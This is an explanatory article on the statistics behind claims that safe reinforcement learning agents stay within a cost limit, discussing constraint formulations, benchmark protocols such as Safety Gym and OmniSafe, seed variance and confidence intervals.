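# Statistical standards for claiming that a reinforcement learning agent stays within a safety limit

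## What does it mean to say that an agent stays within a safety limit?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm below a fixed limit. Researchers usually train an agent a handful of times, average the harm over those trainings, and call the agent safe if the average is below the limit. Whether that is adequate evidence depends on what "within the limit" means. The phrase covers several claims, and the same data support some of them much better than others.

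### Reward, cost and policy

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of tasks such as driving a wheeled robot to a marked spot on a cluttered floor, then to another, until time runs out. At every time step the environment computes a reward, which is higher when the robot moves towards its goal, and a separate cost, which is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard (a circle on the floor that it should avoid) and 0 otherwise. One trial from start to end is an episode, and the environment shuffles the layout before each one.

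Training produces a policy, a fixed rule (here a neural network) that turns sensor readings into actions. Each training run starts from a random number, the seed, and different seeds give different policies even when nothing else changes. Randomness later in training also contributes to these differences. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021), a study of simulated robots, compared pairs of runs that shared their initial network and early experience but no later randomness. The correlation between their scores was around zero.

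Ray and colleagues argue for keeping cost separate from reward, rather than subtracting a penalty for each hazard step, because nobody can work out the right penalty in advance. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A limit also suits most safety requirements, because reducing cost below a certain point adds no useful safety.

The standard mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost function and a limit, d. For a policy π, let C be the total cost of one episode, c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T, and let J_C(π) be the expected value of C, its average over endlessly many episodes. The aim is the highest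 expected reward among policies that satisfy

J_C(π) ≤ d.

The mathematics does not supply d. In Safety Gym the environment provides the costs and the human designer picks the limit.

Suppose a team trains the robot five times, runs each finished policy for many episodes, and finds mean episode costs of 14, 18, 19, 22 and 38 against a limit of 25. The average is 22.2, so by the usual practice the agent is safe.

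### Four readings of the limit

The condition above limits an average, but an agent can be constrained in other ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven formulations. A limit on expected cost is among the most popular, partly because cost then has the same additive form as reward, which suits well-studied algorithms. A chance constraint limits a probability, for example by requiring that no more than 5% of episodes cost more than d. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. A CVaR constraint might require that the 5% of episodes with the highest costs have a mean cost of at most d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives medical treatment as a use for CVaR, where the concern is a rare but severe run of side effects. The strictest constraint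 never permits a violation.

Two invented policies show how much these readings can differ. Each drives the robot for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. The steady policy clips the edge of a hazard in every episode, with a total cost of 18 in half the episodes and 22 in the other half. The erratic policy avoids every hazard in 95 episodes, but in each of the other five the robot gets stuck in a hazard for 400 steps.

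| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 20 | 20 |
| Episodes costing more than 25 | 0% | 5% |
| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | 22 | 400 |
| Episodes with any hazard contact | 100% | 5% |

The two policies have equal expected cost, and both pass on that measure. Their CVaRs differ widely, and the erratic policy's falls to 25 only if the "worst" share includes 80 of every 100 episodes. But if the rule is that the robot must not touch a hazard at all, the erratic policy does better, because the steady policy touches one on every trip. The steady policy is the better choice if the hazards are puddles and the danger comes from long exposure to water. If the hazards are live rails, the first touch is what matters, so the erratic policy is preferable, although it would be better to use neither.

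A claim of "no violation ever" must also specify whether the limit applies to each episode's total cost or to each step. Wachi and colleagues list both versions, and each requires the limit to hold with probability 1. The steady record is consistent with never exceeding a budget of 25 per episode, but both records violate a ban on contact. No record can prove that a policy will never violate a limit, because a policy that does so in 1% of episodes still has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation.

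Some of the readings imply others. If no episode ever exceeds d, then CVaR is at most d. If CVaR at the 5% level is at most d, then so is the mean, and at most 5% of episodes exceed d. None of the converses holds. A limit on the mean is a particularly weak guarantee. If the mean is 20 and costs cannot be negative, Markov's inequality shows only that at most 80% of episodes (20/25) reach a cost of 25.

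An expected-cost constraint can guarantee a chance constraint, but it may be much stricter than necessary. The probability of at least one hazard step in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of hazard steps, so an expected cost below 0.05 ensures that at most 5% of episodes include a hazard step. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that the expected-cost form is a conservative substitute for the probability form. The erratic policy, for example, meets the 5% target even though its expected cost is 400 times the 0.05 limit. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a small drone to fly between waypoints without collisions. They also note that a suitable cost can imply a limit on the probability of collision but that the two are not equivalent, and they extended their training method to take probability limits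 directly.

### Consecutive cost steps

A full list of episode costs doesn't show how the cost built up within each episode. A cost of twenty may come from twenty separate unsafe steps or from twenty in a row. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to expected cost because it treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They propose a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, EMCC divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. It then takes the largest of these fractions in each batch of training episodes and averages those maxima over a stretch of training. The average can also be limited to the highest maxima, as in CVaR.

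EMCC was tested on a toy task, Circle2D, in which the agent earns reward by approaching the centre of a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside it. On the hardest layout, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC both had a cost of 0.11 per training step, but in the last third of training their EMCC values were 0.20 and 0.50 respectively. Episodes there last 50 steps, so these values correspond to unsafe stays of about 10 and 25 steps. With only three seeds per algorithm, the exact gap is unreliable, but the comparison shows that agents with equal total costs can behave very differently.

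EMCC is also insufficient on its own. The algorithm with the lowest value in that last third, 0.19, had settled on a short route straight through the forbidden circle, and its final policies had a cost of 9 per episode against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading the metric together with the cost curve. A designer concerned about long stays could also keep the ordinary framework and assign a higher cost to each successive unsafe step.

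### Safety during training and afterwards

CPO was safer than WCSAC during training, but WCSAC was safer afterward. CPO's finished policies averaged a cost of 8.28, well over the limit of 5, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01. Which algorithm is safer overall depends on whether harm done during training counts. It usually doesn't in a simulator, but it does on a real factory floor, where every training episode can break something.

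Claims about safety during training also vary in strength. Ray and colleagues measure it by the cost rate, the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. Multiplying this rate by the average episode length gives the average cost per training episode, which can be compared with d. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set a stronger standard, requiring the policy used in each episode to satisfy J_C ≤ d. Suppose a robot's expected cost is 60 for its first 1,000 episodes and 20 for the next 9,000. The average is 24, so the robot meets a limit of 25 on average but violates the stronger standard throughout the first 1,000 episodes. Meeting the stronger standard requires enough prior knowledge of the robot's dynamics to identify at least one safe policy before learning starts. For many constrained algorithms, the safety claim applies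 only once training has converged. The five costs in the running example likewise describe finished policies, so they are not evidence of safety during training.

### One policy, or the method that produced it

A safety claim can also be about one trained agent or about the algorithm that trains agents, and this ambiguity matters more for the statistics than any of the others. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) draws the same distinction for classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into classes. A company that sells an instrument for identifying blood cells installs one trained classifier in it, so the company needs to know how accurate that classifier is. If a company instead sells an email program that learns each user's idea of junk mail, it needs to know how well the learning algorithm performs when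 it trains afresh.

In reinforcement learning, a policy claim is that one particular trained policy stays within the limit, while a method claim is that the training method produces policies that do. Running a policy for more episodes tests only the policy claim. If the team runs the policy that scored 38 for another ten thousand episodes, it will know that policy's mean cost very precisely, and will almost certainly find it too high. But it will learn almost nothing about what a sixth seed would produce, because finding that out requires training again.

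The arithmetic is short. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of true mean cost between policies from different seeds, and σ_w the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. With R training runs and E episodes for each, the overall average has variance

σ_b²/R + σ_w²/(R × E).

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a study's average and the true value. If σ_b is 9, about what the five runs suggest, and σ_w is 20, five runs of 100 episodes each give a standard error of 4.1. Increasing the episodes to 10,000 per run lowers it only to 4.0, because the first term does not contain E. Spreading the original 500 episodes over 20 runs of 25 lowers it to 2.2.

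A single run can support some claims. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for pretrained models, accepts one seed for a measurement whose spread is small and visible within the run, but not for the claim that a method is stable across runs, because stability itself varies with the seed.

The method claim is ambiguous. It may mean that the average over seeds is below the limit, or that most seeds, perhaps 95%, yield a policy below it. In the example, the average of 22.2 is below the limit, but one policy in five is well over it, at 38. A buyer who will train once and deploy the result has reason to care about the share of policies that exceed the limit. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a confidence interval around the mean expresses certainty about the mean, not how much individual agents differ.

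### The estimand

In clinical trials, the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate is called the estimand. ICH, the international council that harmonises drug-trial guidelines, published its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, usually cited as E9(R1), in 2019. The addendum distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, which is the method of computing an answer, and the estimate, which is the resulting number. Under the addendum, investigators define the estimand before the trial and then choose a design and an analysis to suit it.

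The FDA's edition of *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) lists what the definition must contain: the treatment, the population of patients, the variable obtained for each patient, and a summary of that variable over the population. For a method claim, the treatment corresponds to the training method with its settings and training budget. The population is the range of seeds and floor layouts, the variable is episode cost, and the summary is a mean, a probability or a CVaR.

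The guideline also requires a decision about intercurrent events, which occur after treatment begins and change what a measurement means or whether it exists. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug or die, or a robot may fall over. Eckel and colleagues compared algorithms on a hopping task that ends early when the robot fails. In the first third of training, one algorithm had lower episode costs than another but also much shorter episodes, so some of its apparent safety came from having less time to do harm. An investigator might count costs only up to the fall, or might treat the fall itself as a failure. The FDA text calls for particular care with the first approach when the event is more common under one treatment than another, as in the hopping task.

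For the five runs, an estimand might be the mean total cost of a 1,000-step episode, taken over seeds and random layouts, under the policy that this method produces after ten million training steps. Each step lost to a fall counts as a cost of 1. The estimator is the plain average of the five run means, and the estimate is 22.2. The share of seeds with a mean cost above 25 is a different estimand, and its estimate from the same data is one in five.

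A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure that, over many repetitions of the study, produces ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. A null hypothesis is the statement that a test retains unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. For a safety claim, the prudent null hypothesis is that the true cost is above the limit. A false positive, or type I error, is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which here means declaring an unsafe method safe. Power is the probability that a study supports a claim when the claim is true by a stated margin, and it depends heavily on that margin. For example, with a standard error of about 4, a method whose true mean cost is 24 would pass a test against a limit of 25 hardly more often than one whose true mean cost is exactly 25.

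## How do safe reinforcement learning papers decide that an agent is within the limit?

Safety Gym compared the limit with an average over a few training runs, as was common in 2019. Later benchmarks changed the tasks and the software but kept this comparison.

### The Safety Gym protocol

Before Safety Gym, researchers had no agreed way to compare constrained agents. Some compared plots of cost during training and preferred the algorithm with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted unsafe events. Ray and colleagues proposed three measurements for every training run: the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training. In their experiments, they set the limit at a cost of 25 per episode for every task. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so an agent may act unsafely in up to 2.5% of them. They trained each algorithm three times on each task, for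 10 million steps with the two simpler robots and 100 million with a four-legged one.

One ranking rule places every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that stays within it, regardless of reward. Between two agents that stay within it, one ranks higher if it is better on reward or cost rate and no worse on the other.

To compare algorithms across tasks, they computed each run's violation, max(0, J_C − d), and divided it by the violation of an agent trained with no limit. They then averaged the results over runs and tasks. Because they computed violations before averaging, a run below the limit counts as zero and cannot offset a run above it. In the running example, the five violations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 13, with a mean of 2.6. If an agent trained without a limit has a J_C of 65, its violation is 40, and the normalised score is 2.6/40 = 0.065.

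Over all 18 tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had an average violation score of 0.026 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.018. Both algorithms subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, raising the penalty while cost is above the limit and lowering it while cost is below. CPO, which recalculates its penalty at every update, scored 0.593. Ray and colleagues ask for an average violation of zero, "or within noise of zero", but don't specify how large the noise can be. They conclude that the Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints". Since no run can score below zero, the positive averages show that at least some of the Lagrangian runs ended above the limit.

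### Safety-Gymnasium: a mean on one side of a line

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt and enlarged this suite and released a library of 16 algorithms with it. They kept the limit of 25 and evaluated with 10 iterations and about three seeds. Their main table lists a normalised cost, which is the mean cost divided by 25, with no standard deviation or interval. Entries that breach the limit are grey and those that comply are black, except that the compliant algorithm with the highest reward is green. Because the measure is based on a mean, a low-cost run can offset a high-cost one. The running example has a normalised cost of 0.89, so it would appear in black.

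Some entries are almost exactly at the limit. RCPO, another Lagrangian algorithm, has a normalised cost of 0.99 on a task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals. TRPO-Lagrangian has 1.00 on a box-pushing task, and PCPO, a relative of CPO, has 1.01 on a task in which an ant-shaped robot presses buttons. Before normalisation, the RCPO and PCPO costs are 24.66 and 25.35, so the first is within the limit and the second is over it, although they differ by less than one unsafe step per episode. If these runs varied as much as those in the running example, an average over three runs of ten episodes would have a standard error of about 6.

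Results near the limit are expected, because a constrained algorithm's objective doesn't reward reducing cost further once it is below the limit, and a Lagrangian algorithm then relaxes its penalty. About one in eight of the table's entries for constrained algorithms is within 10% of the limit.

Ji and colleagues also write that all the safe algorithms keep their average costs within the limit on the velocity tasks, in which simulated bodies must move fast without exceeding a set speed. However, four of the 48 entries in their table exceed the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost is 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid and 1.01 times on the half-cheetah. On the swimmer, FOCOPS is at 1.30 times the limit and PPO-Lagrangian at 1.11 times. The claim does hold if each algorithm's costs are averaged over the six tasks, which brings TRPO-Lagrangian down to 0.98 times the limit. But a cost far below the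 limit on the ant doesn't make the humanoid any safer.

The same work compares three implementations of TRPO-Lagrangian: SafePO (the new library), Safety Starter Agents (which OpenAI released with Safety Gym) and RL-Safety-Algorithms. The table gives their normalised costs on the velocity tasks, with breaches in bold.

| Task | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
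| Ant | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Half-cheetah | **1.01** | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Hopper | 0.71 | **1.11** | 0.57 |
| Humanoid | **2.38** | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Swimmer | 0.84 | **1.67** | **1.02** |
| Walker | 0.77 | 0.67 | **1.34** |

On five of the six tasks, whether TRPO-Lagrangian is "safe" depends on the implementation. The humanoid entry of 0.01 comes from an agent that earned only 5% of an unconstrained agent's reward, so it had probably barely learned to run. The other disagreements are harder to interpret because each number comes from about three runs and has no measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the code and how much from chance.

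### OmniSafe: means with a spread

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), by a largely overlapping team, presents a software library for safe reinforcement learning research. The library's results page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, gives a standard deviation beside each mean, again with a limit of 25. The benchmark script on the page lists five seeds.

Many verdicts look unreliable given the size of the deviations. On CarButton2, in which a wheeled robot presses buttons among hazards and moving obstacles, the algorithm TRPOSimmerPID has a cost of 20.40 ± 12.77. The mean is within the limit, but one standard deviation above it is 33. If 12.77 is the standard deviation across five runs, the standard error is 5.7, and the mean is less than one standard error below the limit, as in the running example. This agent's average reward was negative, so it also did poorly at the task. PPO-Lagrangian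 has a cost of 21.72 ± 32.06 on CarGoal1, a driving task, and the algorithm CUP has a cost of 24.69 ± 20.54 on the humanoid.

Because costs cannot be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean is a warning that some costs may be far above the average. TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid, the combination with the normalised cost of 2.38 above, has a cost of 59.56 ± 117.37 in OmniSafe. OmniSafe describes its results as coming from 10 assessment iterations over multiple seeds, which does not make clear whether the deviation is between runs or between episodes. If it is between five runs, the figures are consistent with four runs with costs near 1 and a fifth near 294. A designer would respond differently to an algorithm that usually works but occasionally fails very badly than to one that is always at twice the limit.

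The two benchmarks also allow a rough check on repeatability, because they share eight navigation tasks. On two of these, PPO-Lagrangian is within the limit in one benchmark and over it in the other. Its cost on CarButton1 is 11.87 in Safety-Gymnasium and 55.50 in OmniSafe. On PointButton1, the same kind of task with a simpler robot, the costs are 32.98 and 20.80. A reader who saw only one of the tables would have found a definite answer for each task. The libraries differ in their code, so new seeds may not be the whole reason for the changes.

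Some entries have no spread. OmniSafe includes two algorithms that end an episode when its cost reaches the limit, and ten of their sixteen navigation results are exactly 25.00 ± 0.00. Ji and colleagues explain in a footnote that the stopping rule produces these values. A mean of 25 complies with a limit of 25, but here it means that every evaluated episode reached the limit and was stopped. The results don't show what the robot would have done next, and a real robot that halts in a hazard may remain in danger.

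Like an average, a plot of episode costs can hide the worst outcomes if it omits outliers. OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the distribution of all episode costs during training, over five seeds, and judges algorithms partly by their largest violations. According to its captions, however, the plots omit data points beyond three standard deviations. For the erratic policy from the previous section, the standard deviation of episode cost is 87, so the cut-off is about 282, well below the 400 of its bad episodes. The filter would remove all five dangerous episodes and make the agent look perfectly safe.

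The developers conclude from these plots that P3O is safer than PPO-Lagrangian, because less of its distribution lies beyond the limit. In OmniSafe's results table, however, finished P3O policies have a higher mean cost than finished PPO-Lagrangian policies on 11 of 14 tasks. On the humanoid, the costs are 126.4 ± 193.76 for P3O and 5.87 ± 9.46 for PPO-Lagrangian. Both findings could be true, since the plots cover four tasks and show training rather than finished policies. But deviations as large as P3O's suggest a few extreme values, which such a filter is likely to remove.

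### The offline protocol in 2026

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without letting it act while it learns. Papers on safe offline agents commonly use the DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) benchmark. In their version of the usual test, a policy counts as safe if its mean episode cost, divided by the limit, is at most 1.

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a new method called FOCAL. They trained it three times on each of 26 tasks and ran each policy for 20 episodes. The limit was 10 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the rest. They report that FOCAL stayed within the limit on every task.

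Their table gives the standard deviation across the three runs, so a reader can work out some of what the means hide. On CarGoal2 the normalised cost is 0.65 ± 1.10. Three non-negative numbers can have that mean and standard deviation only if one is about 1.9 and the other two are close to zero. One of the three training runs therefore produced a policy with nearly twice the permitted cost, yet the entry still counts as safe.

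A similar calculation works for the other tasks. If three numbers have mean m and standard deviation s, the largest is at least m + s/√3. CarButton2, at 0.91 ± 0.41, must therefore include a run at 1.14 or higher. Two of the simulated driving tasks, at 0.89 ± 0.22 and 0.86 ± 0.28, must each include a run slightly above 1. So on at least four of the 26 tasks, at least one of FOCAL's three policies exceeded the limit in its own evaluation. With 20 episodes per policy, noise could explain the small excesses as well as some of the passes.

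LSPC, one of FOCAL's competitors, has the same pattern in its results. Its normalised cost on the swimmer is 0.62 ± 1.07, which implies one bad run at about 1.85 and two with almost no cost.

The test also measures a weaker kind of safety than FOCAL is designed for. The method is meant to keep the agent in states from which it can avoid every future violation, whereas the benchmark limits an average over episodes. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they used the standard protocol so that their results could be compared with earlier ones.

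### The case for averaging over a few seeds

Researchers have good reasons to use few seeds, and the first is the amount of computing that more would require. The Safety Gym experiments covered five algorithms, 18 tasks and three seeds. At the training lengths above, that comes to about 11 billion simulated steps, and ten seeds would have needed 36 billion. Ray and colleagues call the full set computationally taxing and recommend six tasks to researchers with less computing power, which cuts the steps by about four-fifths. Requiring dozens of seeds for every entry would shut out many university groups or push them towards fewer tasks, and we may learn less from testing an algorithm on one task with fifty seeds than on ten tasks with five.

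A second defence is that these tables exist to rank methods, and the policies are not about to be deployed. For ranking, the evidence is often stronger than a single entry suggests. Each algorithm's overall score in Safety Gym rests on 54 training runs, and the gap between CPO's 0.593 and the Lagrangian methods' 0.026 and 0.018 is unlikely to be due to random seeds. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian cut costs by 98% on the velocity tasks relative to the same algorithm without a limit. More seeds would hardly change the conclusion that the constraint has an effect.

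Common protocols are also valuable because nobody could compare a method from 2026 with one from 2023 if every team chose its own limit, tasks and number of episodes. If only one team adopts a stricter standard, it may look worse than its rivals merely because it reports more of its failures.

The computation required is a good reason to limit the number of training runs, but not to limit evaluation episodes or omit the results of individual runs. In Safety Gym, evaluating a finished policy for another hundred episodes would take 100,000 steps, or 1% of the steps used to train one of the simpler robots. Reporting the safety cost of each of the three or five runs takes no extra computation, and would have made the reconstructions above unnecessary.

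The ranking defence has a more serious weakness, because the ranking depends on the verdicts. On PointGoal1 in Safety-Gymnasium, CPO earned 78% of an unconstrained agent's reward at a cost of 27.44, while TRPO-Lagrangian earned 72% at a cost of 22.87. TRPO-Lagrangian ranks higher only because CPO is 2.44 over the limit, which puts it below every compliant algorithm. With about three seeds, a difference of that size could easily reverse if the experiment were repeated. Picking the compliant algorithm with the highest reward makes this worse, because reward and cost tend to rise together. The winner will often be close to the limit, and sometimes its average will have fallen below the limit by luck.

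How much such a reversal matters depends on what the cost measures. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) observe in *SB-TRPO* that most earlier work uses positive limits, such as 25 in Safety-Gymnasium. They accept positive limits for costs such as battery use or wear, but argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, so the target there should be zero. With a limit of zero, safe runs could no longer offset unsafe ones in the average, because costs cannot be negative and a mean of zero therefore requires zero cost in every run. However, a few runs with zero cost would still be weak evidence that the next run will have zero cost.

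Researchers rank methods and also claim that some of them stay within the limit. Keswani and colleagues say in their abstract that FOCAL satisfies the constraints on all evaluated tasks. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that their method "reliably enforces safety constraints" on the same benchmark, even with small cost limits. A mean cost below the limit cannot establish that a method is reliable, because reliability depends on how often the method fails.

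## How far can an average over a few training runs be trusted?

Suppose the team in the running example had stopped after three training runs instead of five. It could have got any of ten sets of three costs. Eight of these sets have a mean of 25 or less, and two have a mean of about 26. Four of the ten leave out the run that scored 38, so they contain no evidence that the method can produce an unsafe policy.

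Since 2017, several groups have trained the same algorithms many times to see how much the results vary. Most of these studies compare algorithms by reward, not by whether they stay within a limit. Much of what they found also applies to safety claims, but one of the most popular remedies would make those claims less reliable.

### Same algorithm, different seeds

The best-known demonstration comes from Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO, the algorithm to which TRPO-Lagrangian adds a cost penalty, ten times on the half-cheetah, changing only the seed. They then put the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a significance test gave a p-value of 0.0016. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed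 one if there is no true difference.)

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so anyone who looks for a striking split will probably find one, and the exact p-value deserves little weight. But five runs was a lot at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a study of statistical power, notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

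Results also depend on the code used to implement an algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO from three codebases with the same settings, and on the half-cheetah the mean rewards over five runs were 1,939, 834 and 205. The standard errors were between 140 and 317, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences. More seeds would have reduced the uncertainty about each implementation's mean but would not have removed the differences between implementations. Anyone making a claim about a method therefore has to name the code as well as the algorithm.

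Publishing the seeds lets others repeat a result, but it doesn't show that the result holds for other seeds. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a system for training agents in the Gazebo robot simulator, reports that five runs of the standard algorithm PPO with the same seed gave learning curves that coincided, while five runs with different seeds spread widely. The environment's seed, the settings and the hardware were the same throughout, so the training seed caused the spread.

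*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained agent to a single rat. Biologists don't judge a subspecies by one rat's run through a maze, and one trained agent is likewise too few to judge an algorithm.

### How many runs does an interval need?

An interval is a natural way to show the uncertainty in a mean over a few runs, but an interval computed from so few runs can itself be wrong.

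Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined this on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games on which an agent may practise for only two to three hours. Papers using it mostly reported three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from this pool to simulate many small studies. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much between the simulated studies that a stable estimate needed 50 to 100 runs. One algorithm, DER, may have been better than another, OTR, although the published scores suggested the opposite.

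Agarwal and colleagues recommended the stratified bootstrap because few laboratories have the resources for 100 runs. For each game, a computer draws runs at random from those observed, with replacement, until it has as many as the original dataset had for that game. Sampling each game separately preserves its weight. The computer then calculates the summary from all the sampled runs. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Agarwal and colleagues tested the intervals' coverage, or how often they contained the true value, against 200 runs of DER. Coverage was good with ten or more runs per game, but with three the intervals were too narrow.

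Researchers still use three training runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) computes its Atari intervals from three runs per game and 50,000 bootstrap repetitions. The repetitions make the calculation stable, but they add no information about how other seeds would perform. Resampling three runs from one game can produce only ten different combinations, none of which can contain a result worse than the worst of the three.

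Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested bootstrap intervals more stringently. They ran eight algorithms in each of 14 small environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart, about 334,000 times per pairing, or about 37 million runs in total, to closely approximate each algorithm's true performance. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and counted how often the intervals missed that performance. They concluded that researchers should not rely on these intervals with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment.

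The number of seeds needed for adequate coverage depended on how the environments were weighted. Under one scheme, which prevents an algorithm from coming first merely because the weights favour it, the intervals had adequate coverage with about ten seeds but were too wide to separate the algorithms. Even with 100 seeds and equal weights, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

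The recommendations of 10 runs and 100 runs conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests. Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals of one algorithm, whereas Jordan and colleagues scored eight algorithms relative to each other and required the intervals of all eight to be right at once. A safety claim about one method on one task is easier to support in this respect, since it needs only one interval. But it is harder to support with few runs. The Atari intervals work with few runs per game because they pool runs from many games, so three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores. When the claim is that a robot stays within its limit on one task, runs from other tasks cannot be pooled, and three runs give only three scores.

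### Twenty seeds for safe algorithms

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) directly measured how seeds affect safe reinforcement learning, using a benchmark of eight tasks that runs entirely on a graphics processor. In Point Goal, for example, a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. In Humanoid Height, a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling, and in Spider Lift, a six-legged robot walks without putting certain feet down. The limit is again a cost of 25 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe algorithms and an unconstrained one, PPO, on the easiest level of every task with 20 seeds each, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each.

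They then tracked how the 95% confidence interval around the final mean narrowed as they added seeds. They measured the interval's half-width (the distance from the mean to either end) as a percentage of the mean, and averaged it over the eight algorithms and over reward and cost. The last column of the table applies these percentages to a limit of 25. It is only a rough guide, because the percentages for cost alone may differ.

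| Seeds | Half-width | Highest mean cost at which the whole interval is below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% | 13.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 17.9 |
| 5 | 22% | 20.5 |

The running example, with a mean of 22.2 from five seeds, would not qualify.

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that using more than five seeds adds little on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. With ten seeds, however, the half-width of the interval was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but still about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, the intervals stayed wide even with 20 seeds because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy. Detecting such failures matters most in a safety study, so researchers have good reason to use more than five seeds on tasks like these.

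On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, but the next 17 gave different ones. A reader could not have known this from the three-seed interval. The same could happen in the running example, where the standard deviation is 2.6 for the runs that scored 14, 18 and 19, but 9.3 for all five runs. A team that saw only those three would have wrongly reported a low cost and a small spread.

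Tomilin and colleagues also give two results for PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push with the same basic settings. Its mean cost was 25.2 over three seeds in the hyperparameter tests, which is above the safety limit, and 17.6 over ten seeds in the main results, which is well below it. Other differences between the two experiments may have contributed, but a reader who saw only the three-seed result would have wrongly expected the main result to be unsafe too.

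Extra seeds don't help much if researchers still compare the bare mean with the limit. In the main results, each mean comes from ten seeds and 128 evaluation episodes, and a method counts as safe if its mean is below 25. On the middle difficulty level, PPO-Lagrangian is safe on all eight tasks, while PPOPID, a variant that adjusts the cost penalty more responsively, is safe on only four. But PPOPID's four failures exceed the limit by 1.5 at most, with mean costs of 25.2, 25.3, 26.1 and 26.5, and PPO-Lagrangian passes one of the same tasks with 24.9. On the easiest level of Point Goal, the five safe RL algorithms that come close to the limit have means between 24.8 and 25.2. FOCOPS earns the highest reward of the five but cannot win, because its mean cost is 25.1. An interval with a half-width of about 5%, or 1.25, around any of these five means would include the limit, so we can't tell which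 side of it the true mean is on.

### Noise in the evaluation itself

A run's measured cost also depends on which episodes researchers use to test it. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) separated this evaluation noise from real differences between seeds. The task was to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world. Reveron-Fonseca trained one network with memory and one without on each of the same 30 seeds, then replayed each of the 60 finished policies three more times on the same 64 maps. Since the policies were fixed, any change in score between replays was evaluation noise.

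The analysis splits the variance of an average score into four parts. With n_s seeds, n_m maps and n_r evaluations per map, the variance is

σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_seed×map/(n_s × n_m) + σ²_noise/(n_s × n_m × n_r) + σ²_map/n_m.

The second term covers maps that are easier for some seeds than for others. The last term covers maps that are hard for every seed, and it matters only for claims about new maps. It doesn't contain n_s, so more seeds cannot reduce it. With 64 maps, no number of seeds would have been enough to estimate the memory-free network's success rate on new maps to within five percentage points. Similarly, a team that always tests its robot on the same few floor layouts learns little about other layouts, however many policies it trains. Safety Gym avoids this problem by reshuffling its layouts.

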